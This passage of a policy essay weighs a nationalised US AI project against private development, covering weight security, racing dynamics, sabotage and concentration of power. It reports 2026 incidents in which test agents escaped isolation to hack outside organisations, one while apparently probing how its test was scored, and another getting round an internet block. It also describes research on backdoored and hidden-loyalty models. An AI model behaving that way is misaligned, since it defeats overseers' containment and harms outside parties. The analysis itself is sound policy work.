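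Hadshar and Davidson also compare a merger with well-regulated companies, which makes it look less useful than a comparison with the present race would. They think regulation could feasibly control the worst effects of racing between Western developers, but they list this as something they might be wrong about. By December 2026 the United States had only a voluntary accord, which doesn't slow the race in Gan's model because it puts no limit on speed. A merger would be more useful if Congress never acts. But a government unable to pass a licensing law might also run a merged project badly, and Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government.

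### One richer target

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one company, and better access to government expertise. Hadshar and Davidson think these advantages would make its model weights harder to steal. But the weights would be more valuable, so foreign governments would try harder to steal them, and might start before the defences were ready. A very large project might be easier to infiltrate than several companies, because it would have more staff and buildings.

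Suppose, for illustration, that spies have an independent 20 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights of each of three companies. The chance that they steal at least one company's weights is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. If merging the companies into a single project doubled the spies' chance of success to 40 per cent, theft would still be less likely than before. But the spies would get the best model in the country, whereas before the merger they might have got only the third best.

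The companies' risks are not independent, since they buy from many of the same suppliers. If one faulty part would let spies into all three companies, their combined risk could be close to 20 per cent, lower than the single project's 40 per cent.

Hadshar and Davidson think centralisation is more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading widely than to keep them from China. Better defences would stop many criminals and weaker states, but China has excellent hackers and would have a stronger motive to steal from a merged project. They also can't see why the government couldn't protect several companies to the same standard, or make the companies pay for that protection, though they say they are not security experts.

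### What it would take to stop a state

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in their 2024 report on securing model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals looking for easy victims, and level 3 organised crime and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack methods.

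A national AI project would need level 5 security, because its weights would be among the most valuable secrets in the world. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for that level, describes attackers who have the resources of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public. To stop them, a developer would have to keep very few copies of the weights, store them on machines cut off from the internet, and physically limit how much data could leave the building. It would also have to check the hardware it bought and closely watch everyone with access, including senior staff.

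It is very hard to isolate a model's weights while selling access to the model. Serving millions of customers requires copies in many data centres, all connected to the outside world. A state project that sold nothing would have a real advantage, because it could isolate its weights much more easily. But a company could do the same for a model it chose not to sell, and a state project that supplied every government department would have the same problem as a company that sells AI. The advantage therefore comes mainly from restricting access to a model, whoever owns it.

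In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level. The government could share the results with several companies, as it already shares warnings about foreign hackers.

Protecting the weights would not protect the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal such methods and notes that a thief can learn some methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A merged project would give the same researchers access to every company's best methods, so one disloyal employee could reveal much more. The project could let each team know only its own part of the work, but researchers would then learn less from each other, which would remove some of the benefit of merging.

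### When companies lost control of their agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that can carry out long tasks without supervision. The test was supposed to keep these agents apart from each other and from the outside world. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

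The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The company later paused some of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the company had set up the tests wrongly and that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

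On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got round a block on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

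These incidents are strong evidence that the companies could not reliably contain their own models, and weaker evidence that competition was to blame. Rivalry may have left staff too little time to check the tests, but the published accounts point to faulty isolation, a mistake a national project could also make. The Hugging Face attack began inside a single organisation, which shows that putting many agents under one management is not enough to control them.

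Having several companies may even have helped to bring the problem to light. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, so Anthropic may have checked its own tests because of a rival's accident, though the timing doesn't prove it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work without a law requiring it, which is evidence against the bleakest view of race dynamics, that competing companies can never pause. But the pauses were short, and neither company could make its rivals stop too.

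### When the government lost its secrets

Aschenbrenner thinks that only the state can vet AI researchers well enough to keep out spies. But in 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen government background-check files on 21.5 million people. The files contained details of debts, drug use and foreign contacts, and the hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. American officials suspected China. A foreign intelligence service could use such files to choose which government employees to blackmail or recruit.

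In 2016, a CIA engineer named Joshua Schulte copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools. The CIA found out about a year later, when WikiLeaks began to publish them. Its internal investigators called the theft the largest data loss in CIA history. They also warned that if a foreign state had received the tools and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

A theft from the National Security Agency did more damage to the public. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. In May, North Korean hackers used one of the tools in an attack that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the health service trusts in England. Stolen model weights could cause harm in the same way, since anyone who obtained a copy could put it to a new use.

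The government has also kept some very large projects secret. Hundreds of people worked on the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981, but the air force did not acknowledge it until 1988. The air force tested and based it at remote sites in Nevada, and nobody else needed to use it. A national AI project could copy those conditions only if it gave up most civilian uses of its models.

### What the two records leave out

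Counting these cases can't show whether the government or the companies are safer, because the companies failed to control what their AI did, while the government failed to stop people from taking its secrets. A national project would have to prevent both, and it could be good at one and bad at the other. The government's record is also much larger, since it has guarded millions of secrets for decades, while companies have been running large groups of capable agents for only a year or two.

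Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from either record. Thefts that the victim never noticed don't appear, and neither do many secrets that were successfully kept. If Harris and Harris are right about Chinese spying on American AI companies, the companies' record leaves out a great deal.

No government has trained and run frontier AI on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so there is no public record to show how well officials would control it. A national project would probably begin with the companies' researchers, software and habits, and its models would be more capable than the ones that escaped their tests in 2026. Outsiders might also find it harder to learn about its accidents. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a classified project, Hugging Face could still have reported the break-in, but officials could have kept the cause secret from other developers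 who needed to check their own tests.

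## Would military control speed AI development up?

Some critics of a national AI project worry less about accidents and stolen secrets than about momentum. They fear that once the armed forces direct AI research, it will advance faster at home and in rival countries, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Their arguments fit together as a chain:

1. A state treats AI as a weapon and puts its development under military direction.
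2. A rival takes this as a threat and starts a similar programme.
3. Both states make the work secret, so outside scientists, journalists and voters can no longer criticise it.
4. Budgets and careers come to depend on the programme.
5. Stopping looks like defeat, so nobody in charge will propose it.

If this chain of reasoning is right, military control would speed up the country's own research, make its leaders less willing to stop, and speed up its rival too. Some of these effects could occur without the others. For example, a bureaucratic army project might be slow and still be almost impossible to cancel.

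### Why the bomb project went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He later recalled a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. By the end of the year it was clear that there was no German bomb to fear, and Rotblat left. Security officers suspected him of spying for Moscow, and he agreed to tell his colleagues that he was going home for family reasons, so they never heard his objection.

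Joseph Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In 1985 he wrote that colleagues who shared some of his doubts most often stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The money already spent added to the pressure to continue. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilisation, warned President Roosevelt that the project had cost nearly $2 billion and that failure would bring relentless investigation. Germany surrendered in May, and the army tested the bomb in July.

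But Japan was still fighting, so the government had a military reason to continue, and nobody can tell how much momentum mattered. The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case, because the United States was at peace. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The committee's report was secret, so the public could not weigh its reasons. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

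Governments do sometimes stop military programmes. In 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons, although the programme had its own laboratories, staff and supporters in the army. The United States already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers thought biological ones added little. A president who believed that superintelligence would decide the next war would find it much harder to stop an AI programme. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.

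The Manhattan Project's scientists also took one catastrophic risk seriously despite the secrecy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recount in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that some feared the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million, and physicists calculated from known nuclear reactions that the risk was lower. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

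These cases are moderate evidence that leaders find it hard to stop military programmes when they think a rival is close. They are weaker evidence about military control itself, because elected civilians made the main decisions in all of them.

### An official call for a race

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, MeriTalk reported. This was the first of 32 recommendations made with USCC's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), which also proposed multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and recommended that the Pentagon give the project national priority. The plan looked more like the way the air force buys bombers than like the Manhattan Project.

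The Commission said that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies in general, with the leader varying from one to the next, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. A close contest in batteries or quantum computing would not show that Beijing had a crash programme for AGI.

AI companies have also promoted the idea of a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Altman and Amodei both said democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do, and that OpenAI used competition with China to argue against some regulations. Private control therefore does not prevent the first steps of the chain. Even without military control, a company that wants lighter rules or a defence contract has a reason to describe AI as a contest between nations.

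### How much faster could a national project go?

The best estimate of raw speed comes from the research group Epoch AI. Berg and Ho (2025) calculated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 floating-point operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and 500 times the largest run known at the time.

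Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. They first assumed that the government would spend the same share of the economy each year for three years as it spent on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. Four-fifths of the money would go on chips, whose performance per dollar would improve by 30 per cent a year. If all the chips then trained one model for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that nearly all American AI chips would be pooled, which gives about 3 × 10^29.

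Power supply would probably not prevent this. The project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7, but energy companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project's orders priority.

On these assumptions, the project would be about two years ahead of the normal trend in computing. About a year of that lead would come from combining the companies' chips, which would give the project four or five times as much compute as the largest developer has. A civilian agency could pool the chips just as well as an army, and Berg and Ho do not assume any particular level of secrecy.

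More computing power does not necessarily produce better AI, because a company usually runs many smaller experiments before it risks a huge training run, and extra chips do not shorten all of them. Berg and Ho add that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but could also cut off its supply of chips. They also assume ample money and political support. The chips they pool are already in use, so a 100-day run on nearly all of them would leave little compute for research or for the companies' customers.

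Extra money would not make much difference either. Berg and Ho scale each programme's peak year to the size of today's economy. Adjusting the cost of each whole programme for inflation gives another comparison:

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, whole cost in today's prices | About $35 billion |
| Manhattan Project, peak year as the same share of today's economy | $122 billion |
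| Apollo, whole cost in today's prices | About $300 billion |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year as the same share of today's economy | $244 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending planned for 2026 | About $725 billion |

The Financial Times compiled the figure for the four companies after their first-quarter results. It includes warehouses, offices and data centres abroad, so frontier training will get only part of it. Even so, private firms planned to spend about three times as much in a year as a project on Apollo's scale would. To speed them up, a president would have to offer something other than money, such as faster permits, first claim on electricity or access to each other's chips.

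Military control might also slow the research. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and say that fewer developers might mean fewer new ideas. If one company backs the wrong method today, its competitors may be trying a better one, but a merged project might commit most of its compute to the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large share of the best researchers are Chinese nationals. The project would lose their skill if it refused them clearances, but would struggle to keep the secrecy that military control is supposed to provide if it admitted them.

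The evidence for a one-off gain in training compute is fairly good because it is based on known prices and sales. But nobody has measured how much security clearances and lost competition would slow a frontier AI team, so it is uncertain whether military control would speed up or slow down research overall. It is quite possible that progress would speed up briefly and then slow down.

### Would a larger lead allow a pause?

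Speeding up could make the United States more willing to slow down later. Hadshar and Davidson explain that a country with a long lead has less reason to race and can stop without being overtaken when its AI becomes dangerous. Aschenbrenner's plan for a merged American project relies on this.

How much a national project extends a country's lead depends on how its rival responds. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, and a national project gains it eight months by pooling compute but loses three to clearances and paperwork. If China carries on as before, the American lead grows to 17 months. If China starts its own project and gains six months, the lead is only 11 months. Both countries would then reach superintelligence sooner, and the United States would have one month less to pause than it had at the start.

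Hadshar and Davidson think something like this is likely, because a merged American project would prompt China to speed up. China might also try to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Even if the American lead did grow, the president might find it hard to use that lead to pause development, because a government that had justified a huge project by the need to beat China would have to explain why it was now pausing.

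Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a lead helps only if the people who hold it care about safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does. In 2026 Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI paused some of its training, while Trump said that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. A project that answered to him would probably have paused less readily than the companies did, though another president might be more cautious.

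An army project would be easier to stop than several companies' projects, if its commander wanted to stop it. But military control could also make the government less willing to stop.

Fear of losing might weaken that desire further. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. That is far above Compton's limit of three in a million. Their warning is a guess about how officials would think, but people who expect superintelligence to settle a war reason the same way.

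Much safety research is also useful only if someone will act on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that compares how capable an AI system is with the highest level of capability its developers can handle safely. Measuring this gap does little good if nobody will halt development when AI becomes too capable to handle. If racing makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation before a more powerful one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. That may be true of technical work, but powerful models would not make legislatures deliberate faster or treaties easier to negotiate.

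### The Manhattan trap

Even if a race made research faster, it could leave the country that started it less safe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) begin with two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

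If China believed an American project would leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race it. The United States might hide the project, but the data centres, electricity use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

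The risk of losing control of the AI involves a similar contradiction. A country could gain a decisive lead only if its AI improved very quickly, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up. But such fast progress would also give researchers the least time to learn how to control the AI. If they failed, the AI that escaped would, by assumption, be stronger than any army.

A historical precedent gives some reason to doubt the risk of attack. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear weapons programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, though China had no bomb to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that still looked harmless. They think the danger would rise if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

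The argument also depends on what each government thinks the other will do. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Advocates of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that second view and then change two of the scores. They think a race would be more dangerous than its advocates believe, and the prize smaller, because a developer might need to be many generations ahead to dominate a rival. In this table, higher scores are better for the country:

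| Country | Rival | Katzke and Futerman | Advocates of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | The same scores after their objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On Katzke and Futerman's scores, a country that holds back has an expected score of 10p, while one that races has an expected score of 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Even imperfect inspections could give a government that much confidence.

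The last column is much less encouraging. Racing scores the same as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government might still choose to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the scores matters, but the order is enough to cause this problem. To avoid it, they also need to claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation brings other benefits.

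Katzke and Futerman give an example of how much depends on trust. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence they build, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, they will build their own. To make them hold back, a treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

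### Sabotage as a brake

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect military competition to slow AI development, because rivals would sabotage any project that came close to dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the threat of mutual destruction that discourages nuclear war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, when they proposed the idea, ran Scale AI, a company with American defence contracts.

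A state worried about a rival's AI project would begin by spying on it. It might then bribe an employee to damage a model, or have hackers spoil a training run in a way that would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long, and the worried state could sabotage it while workers were still digging.

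The three authors therefore oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites would easily find a huge compound in the American desert, and that China would try to stop the project before it succeeded. Harris and Harris found that attackers could disable a data centre cheaply, which supports the claim that sabotage is possible. However, there seems to be no public case of one government disabling another's frontier AI project.

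Any slowdown from sabotage may also be temporary. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival states spy on a project and damage it. The very strong security that many people want for a national project would upset that balance. If it kept out hackers and spies, a frightened rival would have only missiles left. Better methods might also let developers build dangerous AI without large data centres, leaving no obvious target.

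### Is China racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing to AGI, rather than just competing strongly, when it makes decisions about AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that slowed its own developers and would try to slow its rivals. In 2025 they thought neither country met this definition, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many developers gave their best models away.

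Rendall and colleagues took much the same view in October 2026, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing" to superintelligence. They rely heavily on the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story that China was racing was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that Washington had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do.

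These sources are not fully independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote two of them and Dung also contributed to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). That paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. None of this is first-hand evidence of what Chinese leaders say in private.

Public evidence is mixed on whether China is pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company aims to build it, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. But the government's main AI plan of August 2025 was mostly about using AI in factories, public services and consumer products, with targets for how widely people should use it by 2027 and 2030. Beijing can direct its AI companies, yet it has let them compete and publish their models' weights. It could still be hiding an AGI project, though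 a very large one would need chips that Chinese developers say they lack.

The evidence that the Chinese state was racing for AGI by the end of 2026 is weak, although there is strong evidence that Chinese companies were trying to catch up with American ones. A US national project might push the Chinese state into racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a country that starts one persuades its rival that restraint is pointless.

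The history of the atomic bomb shows how such a reaction can develop. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed from their silence that they were working on a weapon, and wrote to Stalin. Stalin approved a small programme, but he made the bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

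Stalin's atomic bomb programme is fairly good evidence that a rival would respond to a national AI project, but poor evidence of how soon or how strongly. His full effort came after the whole world had seen the weapon, whereas an AI project might produce nothing visible for years. A public call for a race seems to have had less effect. Two years after the Commission made one, China had no known national project to build AGI.

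## Would state control put too much power in too few hands?

A national AI project could beat every foreign rival and still endanger Americans if the people in charge used it to stay in power. The atomic bomb posed much less of this danger. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet President Truman could not use them to force striking coal miners back to work. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against President Gorbachev. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where the opposition had gathered.

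A ruler with nuclear weapons still needs soldiers, analysts and officials to patrol cities, read private messages and run ministries, and they can refuse. AI that matched people at most tasks could do much of this work, so a government with the only advanced AI could use it as a weapon and also to control the population.

Suppose an unlawful plan needs 100 officers to obey, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance rises to 77 per cent. In practice, officers influence one another, and a plan can survive some refusals. In 1989, for example, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army crushed the protests without him.

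Human refusal is an unreliable protection, and automation could remove it altogether. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders, whereas trained people would be more likely to object. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out another risk, that a successful cyber-attack on an automated army could give the attacker control of it.

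### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research group Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It describes three ways AI would make this easier.

A head of state or general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to that leader. This could happen openly and for respectable reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country. The danger would appear only when the leader gave an illegal order. During training, someone has to decide whether the AI should obey a president or a court when the two conflict. If the president's appointees run the project, they would probably make that decision.

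The people who train an AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. The AI would appear to serve its official owner and pass its safety tests, but would secretly serve someone else once the army or a ministry had installed it. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. This could happen in companies as well as in government projects, and a chief executive could use such an AI against the state.

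Experiments give some support to this concern. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, but to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The following year, Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model that its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data found the aim. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not find it.

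Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious. But the results suggest that inspectors need deep access to a model, which a secret government project would probably give to very few outsiders.

The last route is exclusive access: a few officials or executives might have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until nobody could resist them. The danger depends on how far their AI is ahead of the public's. A three-month lead might matter little at today's pace, but it could be enormous if AI were making years of progress in that time.

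Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos to chosen organisations shows why concentrated power is hard to avoid. Restricting a model that is good at hacking keeps it from criminals, but also gives a small group a powerful tool that others lack.

All three routes are speculative. Nobody has used AI to carry out such a coup, and the most extreme versions need AI that can replace whole armies and ministries. Leaders may find AI less obedient than they hope, as OpenAI did when its agents broke out of their tests. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents may act against the regime and citizens who lose their jobs may turn against it.

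This is only partly reassuring, because AI that escaped a dictator's control would not necessarily return power to the public. People without jobs also cannot threaten to strike. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) expect people who lose economic influence to also lose political influence.

### Why one project would concentrate power

Hadshar and Davidson point out in their note for Forethought that a single Western project would have more resources than any one developer has now. It would also have no competitors that could expose its abuses. Researchers at a rival company have the skill to recognise a suspicious model and a commercial reason to speak up. If developers merged into one project, most people with that skill would work for it.

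The dispute over Claude gives this argument moderate support. When the Department of War wanted to remove limits on surveillance, a company refused and said so, which is how the public learned of the demand. The department then turned to other suppliers, so having several companies made the demand public but did not stop it.

A single project would probably also leave everyone else with worse AI. Companies that compete for customers have a strong reason to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, while a monopoly can keep its best models for itself. Hadshar and Davidson think this would greatly weaken the rest of the world, since future AI may be far more useful than today's chatbots. A newspaper investigating the government, or an opposition party preparing a legal challenge, might have much weaker AI than the officials it was trying to hold to account.

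Finally, the project would have closer ties to the executive. The president has limited time, and a single project would get more of it than each of several companies would. The project would also gain more access to the state's other resources, and it and the government would become less independent of each other. A president who already directs prosecutors, police and intelligence agencies would then also have the country's best AI.

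Better design might limit these effects. The government could require the project to let many companies sell adapted versions of its models, or ban it from political lobbying. But Hadshar and Davidson note that officials could reverse such rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. They had seen no convincing plan for stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its checks, and this is the main reason they lean against centralisation.

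They hold this view very tentatively. Power might become highly concentrated even without a merger, in which case a merger would add less danger. Someone might also devise stronger safeguards than they have seen. They think the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is a good or bad version of its kind.

Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do. Suppose a merger cut that risk by a tenth but raised the risk of dictatorship by two percentage points. Someone who put the original risk at 50 per cent would accept the trade, because the risk would fall by five points, but someone who put it at 5 per cent would refuse, because it would fall by only half a point. Hadshar and Davidson did not calculate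 this trade-off.

### The case against private power

Leaving AI with companies would also concentrate power. Only a handful of firms can afford to build frontier models, and nobody elects their executives. Even shareholders may be unable to remove them. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13 per cent of Meta but controls roughly 60 per cent of the votes. Courts can punish a company that breaks the law, but they generally cannot review what it chooses to build, whom it sells to or which values it trains into a model.

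Grey and Segerie argue that AI strengthens the largest firms through a feedback loop, in which more data produces better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company with a temporary lead could make it permanent by filing huge numbers of patents or influencing new regulations. The loop had not produced a monopoly by 2026, when several companies were still competing at the frontier.

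Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warning that AI companies themselves are the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. He points to their data centres, their expertise and their daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. The warning goes against his commercial interest, although he also wants rules that his competitors would have to follow.

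The East India Company is an extreme example of company rule. By the early nineteenth century, this British trading firm governed much of India with an army about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament slowly tightened its control over the company, and the Crown took over in 1858, about a century after the company's first great conquest. The change removed an unaccountable company but did not give Indians a vote.

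Aschenbrenner thinks constitutional checks are better tested than company boards. He points out in Situational Awareness that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans guard against this with a single chain of command and institutions that restrain it, rather than by giving private companies their own nuclear weapons. Several companies with superintelligence might resemble private armies more than a balance of power.

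Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives this position its most careful defence. It considers a case in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes the world's government. In a company, the AI would probably obey the chief executive or follow the company's rules. The chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Nobody designed company boards to govern a country, whereas democratic government is the best way of controlling political power that people have tried.

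The note therefore prefers a government-led project in this case, ideally one that several democracies share, though it doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall. It also recognises an important drawback. A government begins with far more force than any company, and it can monitor a company and take it over if necessary. No higher authority could do the same to a government project, although other countries might threaten war or cut off its supply of chipmaking equipment.

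This makes the choice harder than comparing a president with a chief executive suggests. While companies stay private, the state can restrain them, and they can to some extent refuse or expose what it asks of them. A merged government project would give up that check on the state in order to strengthen the state's control over the companies. That might be worthwhile if a company were about to become more powerful than the state, but not merely because company boards are weak.

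### When a government weakens its own checks

Aschenbrenner says the US government will need to run the project "regardless of the Administration". But his argument depends on institutions that can resist an administration, and a president can weaken some of those institutions without changing the constitution.

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate waste and abuse inside federal agencies. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, leaving it with one member and no quorum. In February 2025, Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and air force, saying that he did not want military lawyers to act as roadblocks.

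None of these dismissals involved AI, and other checks continued to work. Courts ruled against the administration over its tariffs and one of its actions against Anthropic. But internal watchdogs are especially important for a secret AI project, because they can see things that voters and ordinary courts cannot. If an inspector is dismissed, a later ruling that the dismissal was illegal will not reveal what the inspector would have found.

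Congress might not know enough to take the inspectors' place. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman led an investigation into military spending, but when he asked about plants that belonged to the Manhattan Project, the secretary of war persuaded him to stop. Truman became vice president in early 1945 but received a full briefing only after he became president that April. Aschenbrenner thinks the government should avoid repeating this secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's leading officials. That would help, but if most senators were loyal to the president, they might confirm officials who were too.

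The public might not resist either. The Forethought note on world government cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces. Even in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project, 31 per cent approved.

Strong checks can stop a president from abusing military power, as they did in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to parliament. Some soldiers were slow to act, members of parliament got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. AI soldiers might not have hesitated, in which case the members of parliament might never have reached the chamber to vote.

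### Surveillance at home

Watching a whole population used to require a great many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for about 16 million citizens, plus many part-time informers. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million full-time staff.

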